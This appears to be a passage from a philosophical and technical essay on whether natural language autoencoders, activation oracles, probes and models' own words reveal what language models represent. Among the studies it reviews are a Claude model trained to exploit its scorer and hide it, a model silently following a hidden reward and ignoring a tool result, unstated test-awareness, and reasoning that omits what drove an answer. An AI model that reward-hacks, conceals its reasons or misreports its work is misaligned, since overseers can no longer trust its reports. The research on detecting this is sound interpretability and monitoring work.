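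Harding writes that content supervenes on the vehicle that carries it, which suggests that identical states must have identical content. But her information test compares a probe's answers with the true labels, and her test for misrepresentation depends on whether the output improves by some standard, so both tests rely on something outside the state. This makes little difference for grammatical number, since two planets with the same English grammar would have the same labels. But if the label is "the capital of Poland", identical activations could pass the information test on one planet and fail it on another where Poland has a different capital.

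Interventions are therefore the strongest evidence for narrow content, as long as researchers describe the results in terms of the words that go in and come out. The Dallas swap shows that a state leads from "Dallas" to "Austin", which would also be true on Twin Earth. This role could be the state's narrow content, though philosophers dispute whether narrow content is really content. To say that the state represents Texas, researchers have to add that the people who wrote the training text were writing about Texas. They are entitled to add this because they know where the text came from, but they did not learn it from a probe or intervention.

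## Whether describing an activation in words gives its content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn direct mapping into a trained system, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). One language model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. If the second model succeeds, the description must contain a lot of information about the activation, but it doesn't follow that the description gives the activation's content.

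### From a vector to a text and back

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that contains a request to describe a vector, with an activation h inserted where a word's vector would normally go. It writes a few short passages, z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and turns it into a vector ĥ of the same length as h. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one h came from.

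Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each step changes its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It produces descriptions, and training makes those that led to close reconstructions more likely.

To measure success, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the *fraction of variance explained*:

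FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. Suppose each activation were a single number, and four of them were 2, 4, 6 and 8. Someone who always guessed the average, 5, would have squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. If the reconstructor returned 3, 5, 5 and 7, each squared error would be 1, so the FVE would be 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

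The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8, with Opus 4.6 the lowest. For Gemma-3-27B, a model with public weights, the main stage of NLA training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The FVE formula compares only vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims in the descriptions are true.

### Why the descriptions are in English

The formula also doesn't require the text to be in English. The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a code that gives each activation a serial number. The reconstructions would be excellent, but a human reader would learn nothing from the code. Something similar happened in early experiments, where some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE had gone up.

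Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two measures to prevent this. The first is a *warm start* for both models before the main training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginnings of many texts and writes down what a language model would be "thinking about" where each text breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The second measure penalizes the verbalizer during the main training for drifting from how it wrote after the warm start. The descriptions therefore read like reports of a model's thoughts partly because Claude's guesses were written that way.

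The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. But a description could still help it reconstruct the activation even if what the description says is false.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how much depends on the warm start, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its descriptions, but the main training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies doesn't help tell activations apart.

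In another experiment, Claude wrote deliberately implausible summaries. An NLA trained on them reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained on ordinary summaries, although another Claude model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible. The study doesn't call the other claims false, because a model could be thinking about something unrelated to the text it is reading. The implausible summaries still usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a good reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67.

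Even with ordinary summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. The NLA for Opus 4.6 does much better. In the study, 64% of its claims about a text's theme are plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details. But its FVE is lower, at 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't mean more accurate descriptions.

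### Rabbits, mice and rewards

If a description captures something the model uses, researchers should be able to change the model's behaviour predictably by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Opus 4.6 and a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

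The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a vector Δ for the edit. They then added this vector to the model's real activation at the line break:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, however, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning.

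In the rabbit experiment, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely, whatever the original activation represented. In a second experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token in the system prompt, and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the word "odd". But small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through the model's public interface.

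### Invented details

Many claims in the descriptions are about the text given to the model, so anyone can check them against it. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 produced a false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle. Like this one, most of the false claims were related to the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on a related topic worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims were on average more useful for reconstruction.

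The results make sense if the reconstructor uses a claim as a clue to the general region where the activation lies. For example, the name of a Korean chronicle is a good clue to an activation from a text about Korean history, even if the text never mentions that chronicle. The researchers advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which are more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because claims about what the model is planning or deciding are harder to check.

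In one case, the researchers were able to check the NLA's descriptions with a separate method. A user gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and told it to use a calculator tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. The second method, which traces which components affect an answer, supported this. Components for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the one for 92. The tracing result, rather than the quality of the reconstruction, is good evidence that the descriptions were right.

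### Finding a state and explaining it

A description is *faithful* if its claims about a state's role in the model are true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that good reconstruction doesn't show faithfulness. They imagine a description with two claims, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right vector. If so, deleting the second, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, the verbalizer is rewarded when it moves the vector closer to h, whether or not the claim is true.

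They compare this with a police line-up. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out, even if the witness doesn't know what he did on the night in question. They also cite Kripke's point that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning. People once used a certain stick in Paris to fix the length of a metre, but "one metre" doesn't mean "the length of that stick".

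Their other comparison is with Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how a model might get from Dallas to Austin. If the reconstructor produced the same vector from both phrases, they would get the same score, though only the first would help explain the model's answer. A description can also fail by having the right reference but the wrong sense. If the model represents Texas as the state containing Dallas, "the Lone Star State" misstates the content as Frege understood it, even if it makes no claim about the activation's role.

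How far the argument applies to content depends on what determines content. According to conceptual role semantics, a state's content depends on how the model uses the state, so a description that is wrong about the use is probably wrong about the content too. Someone who thinks content depends mainly on the information a state carries could accept that the state in the example represents bad news, whatever the model does with it.

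In the editing experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" changed what the model did, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word only selected a different region of activation space. The researchers learned what a vector from that region does by adding it to the model and watching the output. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a misleading word that selected the same region.

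They are right about the score, but the experiment shows that the descriptions do more than identify activations. If the descriptions were only serial numbers, nobody could predict the effect of changing a digit. Here the ordinary meaning of "penalty" suggested the result in advance, so the verbalizer's vocabulary matched the way the model uses at least some of its vectors. This is some evidence for direct mapping, though it comes from one fragile example.

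The experiment doesn't show which attitude the model has. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edited state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition to give a certain kind of answer. The same problem affects a more practical use of NLAs, finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested. On several safety and ability tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in the NLA's descriptions, though the model never mentioned it in its output. The signs became rarer when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, and more common when they pushed the model's activations towards those for a prompt about being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state registering artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way. If they are right, the NLA has detected a state that distinguishes tests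 from real use, but "the model believes it is being tested" is still a hypothesis about that state.

### The right activation and the right claim

Slava Chalnev developed a similar method independently and tested how well its descriptions identify activations. In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, he took 1,000 activations, generated a description of each and turned the descriptions back into vectors. The original was the closest of the 1,000 activations to the reconstructed vector in 95.7% of cases, and among the closest five in 99.1%. Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. Giving each activation a serial number would score 100% without describing its content.

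Someone who uses an NLA to monitor a model usually knows which activation she is looking at, but needs to know which of several claims about it is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï calls picking out the activation "identification" and picking out the true claim "discrimination", and points out that NLA training rewards only identification. The verbalizer never has to write a description that rules out a false claim.

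He tested both with an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned the descriptions into vectors, and he checked which vector was closest to the real activation. The vector from the NLA's own description was closer than those from descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the NLA's description with one claim changed, the original was closer only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. This part of the test used 35 conversations, and the 95% interval ran from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the true rate could be no better than chance.

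In one conversation, the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered description had "copyright" in place of "trademark". Everything else was the same. Denamganaï measured how much different kinds of change added, on average, to the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation:

| Change to the description | Added error, in degrees |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06 |
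| Light paraphrase, with every claim kept | 1.78 |
| Replaced by the description of another conversation | 23.86 |

The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation, so 0.06 degrees makes almost no difference. Slightly rewording a description while keeping it true harmed the reconstruction more than making it false with almost no change in wording.

A different model wrote the altered descriptions, so a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor could have explained the result. To test this, Denamganaï had that model paraphrase the original descriptions more freely. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to another conversation's description would have, so unfamiliar wording isn't the main reason for the failure.

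A more serious problem with the test is that Denamganaï assumed the NLA's original descriptions were true, and made false versions by adding things that weren't in the conversation. But the robustness study found that an NLA for the same small model made mostly implausible claims. Some of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, in which case even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the original. This makes 60.2% a poor estimate of how well the reconstructor detects falsehoods, though it doesn't make the descriptions any more reliable. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it, and not claims about a model's plans, which matter more to someone monitoring the model.

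### What the verbalizer already knows

A verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may add things that aren't in the activation. *Activation oracles*, which are verbalizers that answer questions about activations, have the same problem. Researchers train oracles with a method called LatentQA. They record activations from a conversation in which they know how the assistant is behaving, for instance because the user told it to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle learns to answer questions about the assistant from these activations, and the researchers can check its answers against the instruction. An NLA's main training needs no questions or known answers, but an oracle lets researchers choose what to ask.

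There is good evidence that both kinds of verbalizer use the activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* studied a model trained to play Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle could extract the word from the model's activations. The conference version adds that the oracles had never been trained on activations from a model given such extra training.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found similar results for NLAs. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions that play Taboo and had the NLA describe the difference. For most versions, the description included the secret word. The most useful activations came from before the user's message, when the model hadn't yet given any hints, so the NLA can't have guessed the word from hints.

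They also added and subtracted activations. In the classic example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should lie close to the vector for "queen". For combinations like this, the descriptions included the expected word 80 to 87% of the time at the most informative position, and almost never included the subtracted word. No text had produced the combined vector, so the verbalizer couldn't have just recovered the words around it. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reversing a direction from a sparse autoencoder shifted the meaning of its description. They caution that agreement with existing labels doesn't show that a description is correct, because those labels are also guesses, based on the texts that activate a unit.

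A verbalizer can use an activation and still report only what the nearby text contains. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that this explains many apparent successes, because an oracle can reconstruct the words near the activation and answer from those. It can sometimes even answer from general knowledge, without using the activation. On three tasks where reconstructing the text couldn't help, oracles did no better than chance, or barely better. When researchers asked an oracle for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had started writing that answer, it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. The answer may not have been in the activations yet, but the oracle didn't indicate that.

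An NLA's description may also include information from the verbalizer's own weights, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The model had learned about those flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned the study, even on general prompts such as a question about the model's hidden goal, and they helped automated auditors discover why the model behaved as it did. The text used to train the NLA didn't mention the study, but the verbalizer started with the weights of a model trained on documents about it. Researchers could measure the verbalizer's contribution by giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the descriptions still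 mentioned the study, that information would have come from the verbalizer.

### What a perfect verbalizer would write

Suppose a verbalizer never invented anything, and its descriptions allowed perfect reconstruction. The three main views disagree about what we would learn from it.

On the Fregean view, the verbalizer could write a sentence that expresses the thought the model is representing. It would describe the states for Hesperus and Phosphorus differently, even though both concern Venus. Reconstruction training encourages this, because describing two distant vectors as just "Venus" would give a poor reconstruction of at least one of them. But the same training encourages the verbalizer to include everything else that affects the vector, such as spelling, grammar and the likely next word. The reader would have to separate the thought from all this other information. If a state represented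 something that no sentence can express, the verbalizer could at best describe it indirectly.

On the Twin Earth view, even a perfect verbalizer couldn't determine what the model's words refer to, because it would describe the twin models' identical activations in the same words. The FVE also wouldn't give any reason to prefer the more cautious "the clear liquid around here is cold" to "the water is cold", because it doesn't depend on what the words refer to.

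If meaning and content both depend on the world, a description in words may be able to give an activation's content. Each planet's engineers would probably make their verbalizer from a copy of their own model, so its word "water" would have the same history as the model's. If words inherit their reference from that history, "the water is cold" would be about H₂O when the Earth verbalizer wrote it and about XYZ when the other one did. Each description would be correct, but a reader would need to know which planet it came from to understand it fully. Using a copy helps less when reference depends on where someone uses the model, as with "the server" in the test and the hospital.

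If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that model outputs have no meaning, then the verbalizer's descriptions have none either. A researcher could still read the descriptions as if a person had written them and test the resulting claims.

### A test of faithfulness

Šekrst and Geld propose using the reconstructor to test claims about a state's role. A researcher edits a claim and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and she should mark it as unverified. If it does, she adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and checks whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. They also suggest listing claims about a state's role separately from details that only identify the state, so that readers can see what the score supports.

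This would be an easy way to catch claims that have no bearing on the model's behavior. But it tests the effect of the edited words, and the original claim could still be wrong. Suppose an NLA describes a state as the model deciding to soften bad news, when the state only represents that the user is upset. A researcher changes the description to "the model is deciding to be blunt" and adds the resulting difference vector to the activation, and the model becomes blunt. That would show that she had found a vector for bluntness, but not that the original state had anything to do with softening bad news.

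She also needs to intervene on the original state and compare the NLA's claim with a plausible rival. If the state represents that the user is upset, suppressing it should make the model worse at answering questions about how the user feels. If it is a decision to soften the news, suppressing it should make the model's message blunter without affecting its answers about the user's feelings. She could ask people to use each description to make such predictions before the experiment, and repeat this for many states and prompts. A description would count as faithful to the extent that its predictions came true and its rival's didn't.

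She would also have to compare these predictions with those of people who had read only the conversation, because those people might guess the results without any description of the activations. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program made a similar comparison with CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing prompts. AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of the edits no better than agents that saw only the transcript. These experiments changed prompts rather than internal states, so they tested whether the tools help to predict behaviour. Even a faithful description might not help with that if the answer was already clear from the transcript. The comparison would be most informative for states like the one in the Taboo experiments, where the model has information that the transcript doesn't contain.

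## Whether a model's own words state what it represents

Suppose a user asks a model about her files and it writes, "The backup is complete." She may hope to learn what the model represents from the sentence itself, since nobody has used a verbalizer on the model's activations. This could fail in three ways.

The internal state that produced the sentence may differ from it in content, for example by representing only that the user expects good news. The attitude may differ if the model represents the backup as incomplete and writes the sentence to mislead her. The model may also use a word in its own way, such as by calling a backup "complete" whenever the program has stopped running, even if files are missing. This also makes the state's content differ from the sentence's public meaning, but it does so consistently, so someone who learned the model's usage could translate.

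### Answers a model recognises but doesn't give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models hold more factual knowledge than their answers express. One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's model Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW", and in 1,000 attempts it never wrote "Volvo Buses".

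They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks the possible answers. If S(a) is the score for answer a, then for each question

K = (pairs in which S(correct answer) > S(incorrect answer)) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

An *external* score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words. It can be the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when someone asks whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe on the activations that arise when the model reads the question together with a proposed answer. A model has hidden knowledge, by this definition, if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one. These were the scores for the bus:

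| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

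Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three fairly small models from Meta, Mistral and Google. The probe gave the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and topic. Its lead averaged 40%, ranging from only 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

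The probe's result doesn't establish that Gemma represents Volvo Buses as the maker of the B58 when it answers BMW, because a probe labelled "correct answer" may detect something else. Gekhman and colleagues trained it mostly on questions the model could already answer. The positive examples were the model's own correct first choices, and the negative ones were wrong answers it gave when they made its choice of words more random. A probe could do well on these examples by detecting answers the model was likely to give. The researchers have some evidence against this, because picking the answer the probe scored highest from the 1,000 answers was right more often (23.7%) than picking the one the model was most likely to write (22.3%). But the probe could still be detecting, for example, a close association between the bus and the company. Without an intervention, we also don't know whether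 the model uses what the probe found.

The probe scored even the right answer, "Volvo Buses", below one half, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected that answer too. It ranked the answers in the right order, but this doesn't show that the model takes one of them to be true.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the state that produced the word "BMW", because the probe read activations that arose after someone had supplied an answer. Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the time, from *dispositional* ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. Gemma might have a dispositional belief about Volvo Buses that wasn't active when it wrote "BMW". Similarly, someone who can't recall an actor's name and says "I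 think it was Martin" may be stating her thought exactly, even if she would recognise the right name on a list.

### A lie means what it says

Suppose two people selling used cars each tell a buyer, "The brakes are new." One believes it, and the other knows the brakes are worn out. The second seller's sentence misleads the buyer because it means the same thing as the first seller's. If it meant that the brakes were old, it would be true. So even when a speaker's sentence means exactly what an honest speaker's would, that doesn't show that she believes it.

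Finding the content inside a model doesn't show that the model believes it either, since a model choosing to lie could also have a state that represents the brakes as new.

Better evidence of a lie would be a second state that represents the brakes as worn and that the model uses elsewhere, such as when estimating the car's stopping distance. The researcher would also want to know whether that state helped cause the false sentence. Gemma's answer about the bus isn't evidence of lying, because the model may have failed to retrieve the right company.

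A probe trained on correct answers might not be the right tool for detecting insincerity. Gekhman and colleagues chose training questions that the model answered correctly, so the model's opinion always matched the truth. The two differ when a speaker is mistaken. Suppose a seller thinks that a car's brakes are worn when they are actually new. If she says that they are new in order to cheat the buyer, her statement is insincere, but a probe for truth would classify it as true. To detect insincerity, researchers need examples on which the model's opinion is false, labelled by that opinion.

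### Machine-only synonyms

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found evidence that models sometimes respond to ordinary English words in unexpected ways. They added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only that word's vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples were requests that ended "Give me a ___ answer", followed by answers with a chosen property, such as being one sentence long. Then they asked the model what the word meant.

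Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the invented word for one-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" in place of the invented word, Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median answer length from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model that had never received the invented word. They call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* for brevity, since people wouldn't normally connect the two.

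They tested other words and longer descriptions in the same way, by putting them in place of the invented word and measuring

score = (new behaviour − usual behaviour) / (behaviour in the training examples − usual behaviour)

A score of 100% means the replacement had as much effect as the training examples called for. The invented words scored an average of 92% over seven properties, compared with 83% for longer descriptions based on the model's answers, 39% for the best synonym and 25% for the first synonym.

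Some of Gemma's odd synonyms may describe the ordinary word whose vector was copied as the starting point for the invented word's vector. The starting word was "accurate" for the three invented words about length and "single" for the other four. One of those four was meant to make the model use the word "like" more often, but its synonyms included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none scored above 5%. The starting word can't explain why "lack" worked on Gemini. But a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that a short one would do, so it would be worth trying the phrase on people.

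A description can also have the right effect while being inaccurate. For the word that produced deliberately incorrect answers, the longer description scored 127%. It instructed the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, or to refuse to engage with the question. Those replies are unhelpful, but they differ from incorrect answers, which can be complete, fluent and confident.

If a model writes "plants lack nerves", the sentence is still about an absence, and an experiment with one strange phrase is no reason to think that the model represents anything else when it writes that sentence. But reading single words as labels can mislead. A researcher who sees "lack" in a list from the J-lens might report that the model is representing an absence, even though the state's effect is to keep the answer short.

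### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can plant a hint to test whether this text includes what determined the answer. For example, they might ask a multiple-choice question about a treaty, then ask it again with an added remark that a professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the remark influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

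*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. When researchers biased models towards an answer in other ways, the models generally gave plausible reasons for that answer and didn't mention the bias. The review compares this with psychology experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused their choices. Some recent models also appear harder to monitor through their written reasoning than earlier ones.

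Even with an omission of this kind, every sentence in the reasoning could match an internal state. "The treaty dates from 1648, so the answer is C" is about the treaty, and the model may represent exactly that while writing it. But "I chose C because of the date" makes a claim about the cause of the choice. If the model picks C only when the professor's remark is present, that claim is false or at best incomplete.

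Explanations can be useful even when they leave things out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanations of its own behaviour help another model predict that behaviour, compared with explanations by outside models that had access only to the first model's inputs and outputs. The model's own explanations helped more in every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Part of this advantage might come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, the only ones in the study that don't write out reasoning before they answer.

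This is compatible with the results on hints. An explanation that appeals to the treaty's date may help someone predict how the model will answer other questions about treaties, but not that it will follow a professor's hint. We may also learn about the model's habits from an explanation that doesn't describe how it reached the answer, just as we can often learn what someone values from her excuses.

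### Training models to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question: which texts activate a given direction in a model's activations, how replacing an activation would change the output, and how removing part of the prompt, such as a hint, would change the answer. The target answers came from outside interpretability methods. For the first kind of question, a separate model used each proposed description to predict where the direction would be active, and the method kept the description whose predictions best matched the actual activity. The trained models therefore learned to reproduce an outside method's labels, including any mistakes in them.

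Li and colleagues proposed that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can. They trained several models to describe directions in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on whole activations, which they hadn't seen in training. The scores are correlations between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100:

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Score |
|---|---|
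| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 21.1 |

The model described Llama-3.1-8B's vectors better than a much larger model did. But its predecessor did almost equally well, so the advantage seems to come from similarity to Llama-3.1-8B, not from being the same model. The larger model's result also suggests this. It needed an extra component to convert Llama-3.1-8B's vectors into its own format, and it scored only 12.6 until the researchers trained that component to align the two models. Strictly speaking, none of the models described itself, because the training changed the model that wrote the descriptions but not the one it described.

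Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say that an advantage of this kind "follows from the architecture", because a model already computes with vectors in its own format, which any other model has to learn to convert. On their view, a model that describes its activations well need not be introspecting, just as someone can read her own handwriting easily without any special insight into why she wrote the note. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes similar evidence from judgements about language, where similarity between models largely explained why models seemed better at reporting on themselves.

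Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, which they call *privileged access*. The model must also have states that represent its other states. The second condition is harder to meet, since every layer of a network uses earlier states without representing them *as* states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector was unusually long might detect tampering very reliably without representing anything about activations.

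Some apparent self-reports fail the first condition. Models can say whether they wrote a text at a high or low *temperature* (the setting that controls how randomly they choose words). But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), their reports follow the style of the text, not the actual setting, and another model that reads the same text does just as well. In other experiments, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations and asked the model to predict the group for new sentences. Singh and colleagues matched the model's success with simple classifiers given only the word vectors at the input.

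A better-known test meets the first condition by design. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added a vector for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude sometimes did, and it rarely reported one when nothing had been added. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on publicly available models and included trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these trials injections too. When the models could choose between "injection", "prompt" and "neither", they still couldn't tell an injection from a prompt. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes the related criticism that models can detect that something is odd without reliably identifying the injected concept.

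Singh and colleagues judge that the best positive evidence comes from Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two OpenAI models to choose things like flats and refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to five features, and the weights never appeared in the training text. The weights the models later reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, rising to about 0.75 after further training on accurate reports. Models without the first round of training couldn't guess the weights. The reports were therefore largely true, though the models may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences instead of observing a choice as they made it.

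Training a model on correct reports about an internal signal can also teach it to produce those reports without relying on the signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning had this effect. Intervening on the signal during training fixed the problem, presumably because the model then had to rely on the signal to keep giving correct reports.

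### Which states can reach the output as words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper on the J-lens, suggests why models can report only some of what they represent. Only a few of the patterns that the lens links to words are strongly active at any moment. The paper uses the term *J-space* for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these patterns.

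The lens is designed to find patterns that promote words, so it would be unsurprising if those patterns affected what the model says. The researchers therefore took each concept's vector instead from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about soccer". They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space part for that of a different sport put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

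In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in its language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Some part of the model still tracked the real language after its reports had changed.

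Sometimes the lens shows no word for information the model is using. Given a passage whose lines were all about 46 characters long, the model continued it with lines of roughly that length, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

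The J-lens works only for words that are single tokens, so a concept whose name takes several tokens could be missing from the list even if the model can report it. The 93% figure is a share of variance, which measures the size of a vector's parts and not how much they represent, so it doesn't show that 93% of what the model represents about soccer is unsayable.

### How far premise 2 holds

Premise 2 of the argument for direct mapping is that when a system produces a sentence, the thought the sentence expresses is the content of the internal state that produced it. The Spanish passages support this premise because the state that led the model to say "Spanish" also determined which author, greeting and currency it named, as we would expect if that state represented the passage's language as Spanish.

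Reports of injected thoughts are poor evidence that a model's words state what it represents. A model may say "A researcher altered my activations" when its internal state represents only that something is unusual. If someone did alter the activations, the sentence can be true even though its content isn't represented anywhere in the model. A researcher who scored such reports only for accuracy wouldn't notice this mismatch between the report and the internal state.

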